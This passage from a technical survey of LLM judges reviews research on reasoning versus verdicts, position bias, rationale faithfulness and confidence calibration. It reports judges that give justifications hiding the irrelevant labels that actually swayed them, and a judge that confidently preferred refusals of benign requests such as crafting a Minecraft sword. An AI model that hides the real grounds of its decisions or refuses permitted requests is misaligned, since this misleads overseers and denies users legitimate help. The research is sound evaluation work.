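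Jayarao and colleagues counted how often a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge was correct in only one mode, thinking or non-thinking. Because the judge had only two options, its verdicts must have differed in those cases, so the counts give an estimate of how often the two modes disagree.

| RewardBench category | Verdicts that differed | Share of these where thinking was right |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.5% | 60% |
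| Chat Hard | 26.5% | 85% |
| Safety | 8.9% | 70% |
| Reasoning | 18.3% | 91% |

The non-thinking verdict therefore matched the thinking one about 95% of the time in ordinary chat and 74% in Chat Hard. Some differences are random, because the judge sampled its answers. But random variation alone would spoil about as many verdicts as it corrected, so it can't explain a ratio of ten to one in mathematics and code. In ordinary chat, the imbalance is a handful of cases and could easily be chance.

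When a judge's final verdict matches its first, it may have weighed the evidence or ignored it. Research on reasoning models in general, rather than judges, is mixed. Scalena and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b often favored other answers before switching to its final one, while Li and colleagues found signs that models lean toward an answer before stating it. Training may also affect how readily a judge changes its verdict. Zhu and colleagues train CAMEL on forced first verdicts so that it learns to revise them.

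Methods that read a decision from a model's activations may detect it late. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) reports that in 41 judges, editing the activations could flip the verdict at layers before the verdict first became readable. The edits first worked at a median of 58% of the way through the network. This result concerns layers within a single calculation, so it can't show whether a rationale written earlier had already determined the verdict.

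In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) added and removed the reasoning behind an answer, not the judge's own reasoning, and had judges decide whether the answer was correct. Qwen3-8B answered 500 factual questions and got 23.2% right. As a judge, Qwen3-8B accepted 57.8% of these answers without the reasoning and 88.0% with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 43.0% without the reasoning and 18.8% with it, and its accuracy rose from 75.8% to 84.0%.

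The reasoning did not always help strong judges. On questions that required combining several facts, DeepSeek-V3.1 wrongly rejected 18.2% of all answers with the reasoning and 10.0% without it. When DeepSeek-V3.1 had written the reasoning, every judge became more likely to accept wrong answers.

When a judge gives its verdict, its own rationale is also in its context. A weak judge may well follow its own fluent mistakes in the same way, though Tu and colleagues did not test this.

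### Does the verdict follow the order of the responses?

Wang, Zhang and Choi measured position bias as well as the loss of spread, comparing GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B with and without a rationale in five answer formats on two datasets. In all 20 comparisons, the average squared change in judgment after swapping the responses was larger with a rationale, although the average change was smaller in seven of them. When GPT-4o used a five-step scale on RewardBench, for example, the average change fell from 0.182 to 0.141 while the average squared change rose from 0.053 to 0.079. Squaring gives large changes more weight, so the rationale made severe position bias more common.

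Saturation alone could produce this pattern. Suppose a judge can't tell two responses apart and gives whichever comes first a probability of 0.55. Swapping their order changes each response's probability by 0.10. If writing a rationale raises the 0.55 to 0.99, the swap changes each probability by 0.98, though the judge favors the first position just as it did without the rationale.

Reasoning can also reduce how many verdicts depend on the order of the responses, as it did for the Qwen3 judge that Jayarao and colleagues tested on mathematics and code. Feng and colleagues checked a different kind of consistency, whether the response a judge scored higher when rating each separately also won head to head. On easy pairs, this agreement generally fell when judges could not explain themselves first. Reasoning may therefore reduce the number of order-dependent verdicts while making those that remain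 nearly certain.

Wang, Zhang and Choi found a similar benefit when GPT-4o ranked six MT-Bench responses at once. Writing out pairwise preferences before the final list reduced the correlation between position and rank from 0.056 to 0.041, but it also lowered agreement with human voters from about 87% to 84%.

Repeating a comparison with the responses in the same order can completely miss verdicts that depend on that order. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four small judges each compared 100 pairs. Repeating the pairs in the same order changed no verdicts, but swapping the responses changed between 19 and 47 of each judge's verdicts. A simple classifier using the judge's activations could partly predict which verdicts would flip. For Qwen3-4B on JudgeBench, its AUROC was 0.76, compared with 0.67 for a baseline that included the margin between the two options. The activations therefore contain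 some information about order dependence that the margin doesn't capture.

### Reasons for verdicts that came from elsewhere

Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, tested whether AI judges mention an irrelevant influence on their verdicts. They labeled the responses in each pair, for example dating one to 1950 and the other to 2025, and then swapped the labels. On 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions, GPT-4o chose the first response 72% of the time when it was labeled new and 42% when it was labeled old. Labels naming an expert or an unknown source shifted its choices by 18 percentage points.

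The judges never mentioned a label in their reasons and instead praised qualities such as clarity and completeness. A date could matter for a factual question, since an old answer may be outdated, but a faithful reason would then have mentioned the date. The prompt put the verdict before the reason, so these reasons could only have been justifications. The experiment shows how easily judges produce such justifications, but not whether they also do so when they reason first.

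Reasoning that doesn't mention a cue isn't necessarily unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) makes this argument about reasoning models in general, and adds that a model may also repeat a hint only to reject it. Automated checks for whether reasoning admits a hint's influence are also unreliable. When gpt-oss-20b flagged such an admission, human annotators agreed only 36% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o.

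Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, compared three ways of eliciting reasons from five open judge models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Most of their tests used two paraphrases of the same summary, so neither should have won. One prompt asked for a verdict and a short explanation. Another told the judge to evaluate accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. The third, evidence-first method had the judge write notes with quotations, locked them, and then had it score the summaries from the notes alone.

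| Measure | Verdict and explanation | Named criteria | Evidence first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal pairs called a tie | about 0% | 71–84% | 82–94% |
| Shift toward a padded summary | 4–11 points | 9–14 points | 0–2 points |
| Verdicts that changed after a correction to misleading labels | 76–85% | 76–82% | 5–22% |

Naming criteria helped the judges recognize ties but made them easier to sway with padding, perhaps because a longer summary is easy to praise as complete. Requiring them to collect evidence before stating a preference nearly removed the effect. This suggests that reasoning is more likely to guide the verdict when the judge can't start by naming a winner, as PaLM 2 did in the girlfriend example.

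The comparison has weaknesses. The printed prompt for the criteria method puts the verdict before the explanation, so judges using it may not have reasoned first. Tapwal and colleagues report no confidence intervals. The evidence-first method also produces more ties, and while ties are correct for equal pairs, they could hide real differences in others.

### Right verdicts with poor reasons

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared AI judges' reasons with those of human experts. They broke each expert's explanation into separate points and asked 19 models to list five reasons before their verdict. Another model then counted how many of the expert's points each list contained. Even the best judges' lists contained only about 40% of the experts' points.

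Judges with similar accuracy could differ widely in how many of the experts' points they matched. OpenAI's o3-mini matched almost 50% fewer than o3. In one example, the user wanted advertisements of up to 100 characters. Both models chose the right response, but only o3 checked the lengths. Instead, o3-mini credited the response for stating that its advertisements were under 100 characters and for using emoji.

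Wang, Liu and colleagues call this "deceptive alignment", a term that usually refers to a model hiding its real goals. Their test doesn't show concealment. If the emoji really did sway o3-mini, its rationale was faithful, and the problem was its judgment. *R-Align* (2026) uses a more neutral name, "spurious correctness", for a correct verdict whose rationale misses the decisive reason.

Rewarding only the verdict seems to make the model's reasons worse. Wang, Liu and colleagues found that agreement with the experts' reasons declined during verdict-only training. When they multiplied the reward for a correct verdict by a score for matching the experts' reasons, agreement rose from 25% to 37%. Accuracy was also higher than with verdict-only training, by 3 points on RM-Bench and 7 on JudgeBench.

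Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, trained judges without expert explanations. They scored each rationale from 0 to 1 on three requirements:

- **Soundness:** the claims are true, and each conclusion follows from its premises. A conclusion scores no higher than its weakest premise.
- **Coverage:** the rationale addresses the important differences between the responses. A separate model lists up to six of these without seeing the rationale.
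- **Decision support:** the established points are enough to justify the verdict, even if every criterion left open favors the other response.

Suppose correctness and instruction-following together carry 60% of the weight, and the rationale shows that A wins on both but doesn't settle the other criteria. In the worst case, B wins all the others and A leads by 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1, which gives a decision-support score of 0.6. The overall score is the geometric mean of the three requirement scores, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

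In one example, the question is how many hours light takes to travel 7.15 × 10¹² meters. Response A correctly gives 6.62 hours, while Response B makes a conversion error and gives about five minutes. Two rationales ended with a verdict for A. One identified the error and scored 0.98. The other described the five-minute answer as "factually correct", preferred A mainly for its presentation, and scored 0.49.

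Rationales often differed in quality even when the verdicts were all correct. Sun and colleagues sampled eight judgments for each of about 12,000 comparisons. In about 3,000 of these comparisons, every usable judgment had the right verdict, but the scores of the best and worst rationales differed by more than 0.25. The researchers trained judges to prefer the better rationale in these cases, alongside training on ordinary pairs of right and wrong verdicts.

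Adding the same-verdict cases to verdict-only training raised the share of RM-Bench pairs that Llama-3.1-8B judged correctly in both orders from 46.7% to 52.9%. Part of this gain could come from the extra training data. With the full method, the share of verdicts on another test set that stayed the same when the responses were swapped rose from 61% to 74% for Llama and from 68% to 81% for Qwen3-8B, although the training did not pair the two orders. Conclusions that didn't follow from their premises fell from 21.5% to 3.3%, while vague claims of correctness without evidence fell only from 35.0% to 25.1%.

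The scores themselves are imperfect. GPT-4o-mini, which listed the important differences, found only 29% of those in a human-annotated reference set.

Sun and colleagues also edited one response in each of 1,000 pairs to change an important point, then checked whether the rationale changed with it. Before training, 34.0% of Llama's rationales and 30.5% of Qwen's repeated a claim that the edit had made false. After training, the rates were 11.1% and 7.3%. The trained judges' rationales therefore follow the evidence more closely, but Sun and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show that the rationales reflect how the judges decide.

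## Can a judge keep the benefit of reasoning and still report its doubt?

A judge can do both to some extent. Several judges now reason and give a usable measure of confidence, but nobody has labeled text preferences with one and then trained an assistant on the labels. Most of these methods take the confidence from a verdict given before any reasoning, a number the judge learned to state, the model's internal activations, or a second model that learned to predict the reasoning judge's scores, rather than from the verdict token that follows the rationale. Rescaling, which takes the least compute, uses that token and corrects its probability afterwards.

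### Decide first, and reason only when unsure

CAMEL, the reward model that Zhu and colleagues built on Qwen3-14B, gives an immediate verdict and measures its confidence by the size of the log-odds:

margin = |log P(A) − log P(B)|

If the margin is at least 5, which means a probability of at least 0.993 for the chosen response, the verdict stands. Otherwise the judge writes a reflection comparing the two responses and then gives a final verdict.

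| Test | Verdicts with a margin of 5 or more | Errors among these | Errors among the rest, before reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 67.3% | 3.0% | 19.0% |
| RM-Bench | 58.7% | 12.5% | 37.3% |
| JudgeBench | 33.9% | 22.9% | 42.9% |

If the probabilities were calibrated, verdicts above the threshold would be wrong at most 0.7% of the time. The actual error rates are far higher, so the probabilities are badly calibrated. A threshold still works because verdicts with larger margins are wrong less often. Zhu and colleagues found that accuracy also rose with the margin in six other models of 8 to 32 billion parameters.

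The reflection is useful only if it can overturn the first verdict. CAMEL's training rewards a correct final verdict with +1 and a wrong one with −1. If the first verdict were right 80% of the time, a judge that always repeated it would earn 0.6 on average without comparing the responses. Zhu and colleagues therefore show every training pair twice, once with "A" forced as the first verdict and once with "B". Repeating the first verdict then earns 0 on average, so the judge has to compare the responses to do better.

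The next table gives CAMEL's accuracy with no reflection, with reflection below the threshold, and with reflection on every pair.

| Test | Never | When unsure | Always |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 90.5% | 92.4% | 92.8% |
| RM-Bench | 74.8% | 81.9% | 84.2% |
| JudgeBench | 65.2% | 69.1% | 71.6% |

Selective reflection kept 83% of the full gain on RewardBench, 76% on RM-Bench and 61% on JudgeBench. It used about 300 tokens per pair on RewardBench and 500 on RM-Bench, compared with roughly 900 and 1,100 for RM-R1, which always reasons.

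Forcing the first verdict may matter less than Zhu and colleagues suggest. They also trained a version without it, sampling twice as many judgments per example to keep the comparison fair. With reflection on every pair, that version averaged 82.7% over the three tests, against 82.9% for CAMEL. Before any reflection, it scored 83.5% on RM-Bench, almost 9 points above CAMEL's immediate verdicts. Training the immediate verdict directly may therefore provide some of the gain from reflecting.

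Rewarding the first verdict for correctness would push it toward certainty, so its margin would no longer be a reliable measure of the judge's doubt. CAMEL rewards only the reflection and the final verdict, and the margins of its first verdicts shrank during training.

The threshold triggers reflection on uncertain mistakes but not on confident ones, as two examples show. For a prompt about how to build a weapon in the video game Minecraft, one response explained how to craft a sword and the other refused. CAMEL first preferred the refusal with a margin of 0.13, a probability of 0.53, and changed its verdict after reflecting. For a prompt about how best to destroy an old building on the user's own property, it again preferred a refusal, but the margin was 5.62, so it did not reflect. When the researchers forced it to reflect, it defended the refusal. Reflection would have corrected 44% of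 the confident mistakes on RM-Bench, but only about 16% on the other two tests.

CAMEL doesn't yet solve the problem of near-certain labels. Verdicts given without reflection have a probability of at least 0.993, and verdicts given after reflection are likely to be near-certain too. CAMEL uses the margin only to decide whether to reflect on a pair.

Someone who wanted soft labels could keep the margin and use it to set them. The error rates above, combined with CAMEL's accuracy in a separate test of different thresholds, imply that after reflection, unsure verdicts on RewardBench were right about 88% of the time, compared with 97% for confident ones. Labels of 0.88 and 0.97 would preserve two levels of confidence. These values would have to be measured for each task, since the same calculation gives 0.62 and 0.77 on JudgeBench.

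*Reason Only When Needed* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses disagreement between answers, instead of a margin, to decide when to reason. The model answers five times in parallel under different sampling settings. If at least four answers agree, it returns that answer. Otherwise it writes several rationales, and a separate scoring model picks the best one. On the MATH problem set, 58% of the problems needed no reasoning, and accuracy was 78.4%, against 75.2% when the model reasoned about everything. Xue and colleagues claim a 62% cut in response time and a 49% cut in computation, but their component tests show a cut of about a third in each (from 3.4 to 2.2 seconds, and from 23.4 to 15.7 trillion operations).

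Agreement between sampled verdicts is a weaker signal when there are only two possible answers. Wrong answers to a mathematics problem rarely match, but five samples from a judge that is equally likely to say A or B will include at least four matching verdicts 37.5% of the time. If the judge says A with probability 0.7, it will reach that threshold, and so skip reasoning, 56% of the time. CAMEL's margin measures the same immediate preference from the probabilities of a single token, without sampling noise, so counting agreement makes sense mainly when token probabilities are unavailable.

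### Rescaling the probabilities

Rescaling leaves the judge unchanged and corrects its probabilities with the help of labeled verdicts. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by one fitted constant. Platt scaling fits two:

corrected probability = σ(a × log-odds + b)

Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted a correction to the token probabilities of a judge that marks mathematical answers as correct or wrong. The correction multiplies the log-odds by 0.72 and then subtracts 0.80, which lowers a probability of 0.95 to 0.79 and one of 0.80 to 0.55.

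When a is positive, rescaling keeps the order of the probabilities, so it works only if the saturated log-odds still rank the cases. If the log-odds are all the same, rescaling is no more informative than a well-chosen clamp.

Results from Radharapu and colleagues suggest that a judge's confidence often fails to rank right verdicts above wrong ones. They used JudgeBench to test seven judges that reason before giving a verdict, and measured confidence from token probabilities. After temperature scaling, five of the judges had an AUROC between 0.42 and 0.52, where 0.50 is chance, so rescaling can do little to make their confidence informative. Only the two larger judges trained with reinforcement learning to reason before judging did clearly better, at 0.60 and 0.64.

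Temperature scaling can work well when the judge's token probabilities still rank its more certain verdicts above its less certain ones. In *Judging with Confidence* (2025), Li, Li and colleagues compared ways of predicting how a group of raters would split between two responses. For Gemma-2-9B, temperature scaling reduced the mean squared error of the token probabilities from 0.116 to 0.084. Sampling 30 rationales and counting the votes took far more compute and gave an error of 0.122.

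Anyone planning to rescale a reasoning judge's confidence can first label a few hundred verdicts as right or wrong and compute the AUROC, which measures how well the confidence ranks right verdicts above wrong ones. They should calculate the log-odds from the two verdicts' log-probabilities, because software may print both 0.99999 and 0.9999999 as 1. If an interface returns only the most likely tokens, the losing verdict may be missing, as it was in Xu's fact-checking tests.

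A correction fitted on one task can also worsen calibration on another. When Agnihotri and Kapoor applied the correction they had fitted on mathematics questions to four other kinds of question, the calibration error of the judge's token probabilities rose on all four. For instruction-following, it rose from 0.20 to 0.30.

### Training the judge to state a probability

A judge can also write a number after its rationale, such as a 70% chance that A is better. Whether training makes that number honest depends on the reward. Let p be the probability that a rater prefers A, q the probability the judge states, and y the label, which is 1 for A and 0 for B. A reward based on the Brier score is 1 − (q − y)², and its expected value is:

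p[1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p)(1 − q²) = 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

Only the last term depends on q, and it disappears when q = p. With p = 0.7, a judge that states 0.70 earns 0.79 on average, one that states 0.50 earns 0.75, and one that states 0.99 earns 0.71. The labels can all be hard, because their average reflects p.

Log loss, the other proper scoring rule, has the same property. A penalty based on the absolute difference between q and y does not, because it makes the expected reward linear in q. The best answer is then 0 or 1, just as with a reward for correct verdicts.

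The Brier reward also penalizes inconsistency, because the expected reward falls by the variance of the judge's stated probability across rationales for the same pair. At the optimum, every rationale for a pair ends in the same probability, so one call to the judge is enough.

Li and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B this way on 50,000 prompts with one label each. The labels came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which took on a random persona for each label to imitate a varied population. They tested the models on 1,000 other prompts with ten such labels each. The table shows the models' squared error against the share of votes, and how often they agreed with the majority.

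| Method | Gemma error | Qwen error | Gemma agreement | Qwen agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, states a probability after reasoning | 0.107 | 0.157 | 78.9% | 72.4% |
| Untrained, votes from 30 rationales | 0.122 | 0.184 | 79.2% | 72.5% |
| Token probabilities, rescaled | 0.084 | 0.117 | 80.7% | 74.0% |
| Trained with the log reward | 0.093 | 0.119 | 85.5% | 82.4% |
| Trained with the Brier reward | 0.076 | 0.089 | 87.1% | 85.8% |

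The Brier reward did best in every column. Li and colleagues think the log reward did worse because its heavy penalties for confident mistakes made training unstable. The trained judges also depended less on the order of the responses. After training, Qwen's verdict stayed consistent in 90% of cases when the responses were swapped, compared with 64% for the untrained model when it reasoned first.

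Much of the improvement probably comes from learning Gemini's preferences, which the untrained judges had no chance to do. Rescaling calibrated Gemma about as well as training did, with an error of 0.083 compared with 0.088 after training.

The evidence from human raters is also limited. On pairs that three experts had each judged, the trained Gemma model agreed with the majority 73.2% of the time, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4. That test measures only which response the judge favored, so it can't show whether a stated 0.70 matches a 70–30 split among people.

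It is also unclear how much the reasoning contributed. Li and colleagues trained other versions to imitate target probabilities, with and without example rationales. The rationales lowered Qwen's error from 0.114 to 0.103 but raised Gemma's from 0.097 to 0.103. These versions learned from 5,000 prompts with ten labels each. They had the same labeling budget as the judges trained with the Brier reward but larger errors. The Brier-trained judges' lower error is encouraging for ordinary preference data, which usually has one label per pair, but the two groups differed in training method as well as labels.

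#### Why written numbers are coarse

*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) points out that models tend to give the same few confidence numbers. It measures this with 1/Σf², where f is the share of answers that use each number. A model that gives 0.9 in 70% of cases, 0.8 in 20% and 0.95 in 10% effectively has 1.9 levels of confidence. The models tested had fewer than ten effective levels, even after training designed to improve calibration, so right and wrong answers often received the same number.

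Their alternative keeps the written reasoning but replaces the written number. The model answers, discusses its own confidence, and then assigns probabilities to two reserved tokens, one for high confidence and one for low. Their relative probability gives the confidence, which can be any value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts this value directly, using squared error against a target that combines the outcome of the current attempt with the model's average success on the same problem. If the model solved a problem in six of eight attempts and the two parts had equal weight, the target would be 0.875 for a correct attempt and 0.375 for a wrong one.

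This design could suit a preference judge. The verdict token saturates because the rationale has already named the winner, but the rationale doesn't settle whether that verdict is right in the same way. A verdict for A with a confidence of 0.7 would become a soft label of 0.7 for A. Fan and colleagues tested the method on models that solve math and coding problems, not on judges. It had the best accuracy and calibration of the methods they compared.

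### Reading confidence from the model's activations

A linear probe is a small model that makes predictions from a weighted sum of another model's internal activations. Radharapu and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a reasoning judge's verdict was right. They used the last token's activations from a layer near the middle of the network and minimized the Brier score on 4,000 labeled verdicts. Half of the labels were human preferences and half came from tasks with correct answers. They left the judge itself unchanged but prompted it to mention any uncertainty while reasoning.

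The table lists calibration error first for the confidence the judge stated in words, then for the probe. The J1 models were trained with reinforcement learning to reason before judging.

| Judge | Human preferences | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.166 → 0.093 | 0.188 → 0.119 | 0.038 → 0.145 |
| Llama 70B | 0.121 → 0.047 | 0.145 → 0.077 | 0.045 → 0.067 |
| J1 Llama 8B | 0.188 → 0.066 | 0.263 → 0.135 | 0.007 → 0.190 |
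| J1 Llama 70B | 0.120 → 0.039 | 0.155 → 0.074 | 0.078 → 0.140 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.194 → 0.077 | 0.107 → 0.059 | 0.027 → 0.106 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.223 → 0.171 | 0.127 → 0.126 | 0.019 → 0.192 |

The probes improved calibration on human preferences for every judge, including those trained to reason, using about a tenth of the computation needed to sample ten rationales. On RewardBench, their confidence estimates were too low. The judges get most of those pairs right, and the probes were trained on harder ones.

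A well-calibrated label can still carry little information about the individual pair. On JudgeBench, the probe's AUROC was 0.71 for Qwen 32B but only 0.52 for Llama 8B, which was right on 55% of the pairs. A probe could get an AUROC of 0.52 by giving nearly every verdict the same modest confidence. Labels like that would do less damage than near-certain ones, but the reward model couldn't learn from them which pairs were close.

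Probes also need access to the judge's activations, which companies that sell models through an API don't normally provide. If someone retrains the judge, the probe may need retraining too.

The calibrated readout that Agnihotri and Kapoor tested changes the model as well. It is the trained component from their mathematics experiment, which their company, FuturixAI, built to turn a Qwen model's final activations into probabilities for a list of options. The judge answers in both option orders, and a Platt fit on 1,024 labeled answers corrects the average. The readout is meant to make a direct judge good enough to do without reasoning. It writes no rationale, so it can't show that a judge keeps the benefit of reasoning.

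With 100 labels each for calibration, this readout had a Brier score of 0.184 on single answers to tasks with a correct solution, compared with 0.222 for the unmodified model's token probabilities. With more labels, a new component trained on the unmodified model's activations closed about half of that gap. The readout's correction also transferred better than the one for token probabilities, lowering calibration error on all four of the other kinds of question. The readout was still overconfident on code, but 100 labeled code answers reduced its calibration error there from 0.142 to 0.090.

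The results were weaker on preference pairs. An ordinary scalar reward model trained on 26 million pairs had a Brier score of 0.079 on RM-Bench, compared with 0.160 for the readout. In the mathematics training runs, the readout's small lead over rescaled token probabilities could be noise.

### Teaching a direct judge to predict the reasoning judge's scores

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the output of another, the teacher. The student can learn just the probabilities the teacher reaches after reasoning, without copying the reasoning itself. *Z-Reward* (Jin, Cai and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba, did this for images.

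The teacher, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, looks at an image and its prompt, writes a rationale, and then assigns a probability to each score on a five-level scale. It does this separately for fidelity to the prompt, realism, aesthetics and physical plausibility. Its training on human annotators' scores includes reinforcement learning, which rewards an average score close to the annotator's, and log loss on the score token after the rationale, which penalizes near-certain scores that turn out to be wrong. The 9-billion-parameter student sees the same image and predicts the teacher's probabilities immediately.

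The mathematics of this step is helpful even when the teacher is saturated. Let t_r(s) be the probability that the teacher gives score s after rationale r, and u(s) the student's probability. The student minimizes the average of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far u is from t_r. Apart from a constant, this equals:

−Σ E[t_r(s)] log u(s), summed over the scores

E is the average over rationales. The expression is smallest when u(s) = E[t_r(s)], so the best student predicts the average over all the rationales the teacher could write. If the judge's rationales favor A 7 times out of 10, as in the earlier example, the ideal student would answer 0.70 in one step. Sampling many rationales estimates the same average, but distillation generates them during training instead of at every comparison. Neither method can recover doubt about a pair if all the teacher's rationales agree.

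The table gives accuracy at predicting which of two images annotators scored higher.

| Model | Accuracy | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| 27B teacher, with reasoning | 89.6% | – |
| 9B, trained on human scores without reasoning | 74.6% | 1 |
| 9B, trained to reason in the same way as the teacher | 84.0% | about 750 |
| 9B, trained to imitate the teacher's reasoning | 83.1% | about 750 |
| 9B student, trained on the teacher's probabilities | 88.6% | 1 |

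The student nearly matched the teacher and beat both 9-billion-parameter models that generated their own reasoning. In separate tests, Jin and colleagues found that computing the training reward from the probability-weighted mean score worked better than using the written score, which can be 4 whether the mean is 3.8 or 4.2.

Jin and colleagues then used the student to train an image generator. Annotators compared the generator's images from before and after this training on 400 prompts, and the share of new images judged better exceeded the share judged worse by 41.3 percentage points. There was no comparison run with a different reward model, so the result doesn't show how much the teacher's reasoning or the score probabilities contributed. They also measured accuracy and correlation with human scores but not calibration, so the student's spread may not match real disagreement among annotators.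 They acknowledge that the teacher's final score sometimes depends little on its rationale.

The method may transfer less well to text. Much of judging an image is perception, which a model can do in one step, but finding an error in a long calculation can require intermediate results. In Subramanian's tests, judges that answered in a single pass trailed GPT-5.6 with reasoning by at least 8 points on JudgeBench unless they had a reference answer.

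### Costs, labels and tests in training

The table below lists the compute needed for one comparison or one scored response, excluding any training of the judge. The last column shows whether researchers used the method's output to train another model.

| Approach | Cost of use | Labels needed | Tested by training a policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason when the margin is small (Zhu and colleagues) | One token, plus a reflection for 33–66% of pairs | A large set of preference pairs | No |
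| Reason when runs disagree (Xue and colleagues) | Five short runs, plus several rationales for 42% of MATH problems | Preference pairs and quality scores for rationales | No |
| Rescale the token probabilities | Almost nothing beyond the judge's normal cost | About 100 to 1,000 labeled verdicts for each kind of task | Yes, on mathematics, with a judge that doesn't reason |
| State a probability (Li and colleagues) | One written answer, with or without a rationale | 50,000 pairs with one label each | No |
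| Read two confidence tokens after reasoning (Fan and colleagues) | One rationale and one further prediction | Problems with checkable answers | No, and not yet tried on judges |
| Linear probe (Radharapu and colleagues) | One rationale and access to activations | 4,000 labeled verdicts | No |
| Calibrated readout (Agnihotri and Kapoor) | One pass per option order, no rationale | 1,024 labeled answers, plus the data that trained the added component | Yes, on mathematics |
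| Distill the reasoning judge's scores (Jin and colleagues) | One token | Human scores for the teacher, none for the student | Yes, on image generation |
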